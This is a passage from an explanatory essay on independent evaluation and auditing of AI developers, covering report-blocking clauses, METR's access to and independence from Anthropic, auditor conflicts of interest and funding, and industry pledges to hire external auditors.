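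A clause that lets a firm block an evaluator's report protects a firm with a harmful product if other firms use the clause for innocent reasons. Suppose every firm hosts evaluators, half have harmful products and block their reports, and a fifth of the harmless firms block theirs to protect trade secrets. Buyers then expect harm of about 0.67 from a firm that blocks its report, and such a firm earns about 0.028. Narrow redaction rights are better for the public because they let a developer protect a trade secret without withholding the whole report.

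If a law required every large developer to admit outside evaluators, developers that now volunteer to do so would no longer be at a disadvantage. Illinois will take a narrower approach from 2028 by requiring yearly compliance audits.

### Pay, access and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens to use the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR says on its website that several AI companies have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on developers for the access it needs.

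Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have to step aside.

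METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it but doesn't show that it would be equally frank about a finding that could stop a major release. The objection about authority seems stronger, because an evaluator that can lose its access at any time has a reason to soften its conclusions, even if nobody asks it to.

Commercial auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because the company under audit usually pays them and can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. All large developers could pay into a fund that a public body would use to hire auditors and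 assign them to companies. The law would also have to guarantee auditors access, or a developer could still obstruct one it disliked.

Rotating evaluators between companies would help keep them from becoming too close to one developer, but few people are qualified. At METR's staffing level, permanent teams at six developers would need about 15 full-time evaluators to study just the one question METR examined.

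Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know which standards the auditors will apply.

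Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from a yearly paperwork check to a team working on site. Anthropic has chosen the more demanding arrangement for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and office space, though Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

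If the hypothetical developer hired an auditor only to check its paperwork, the auditor might confirm that the developer had asked the written questions and reported the answers accurately. A team of biologists with full access to the model could run the two-week test.
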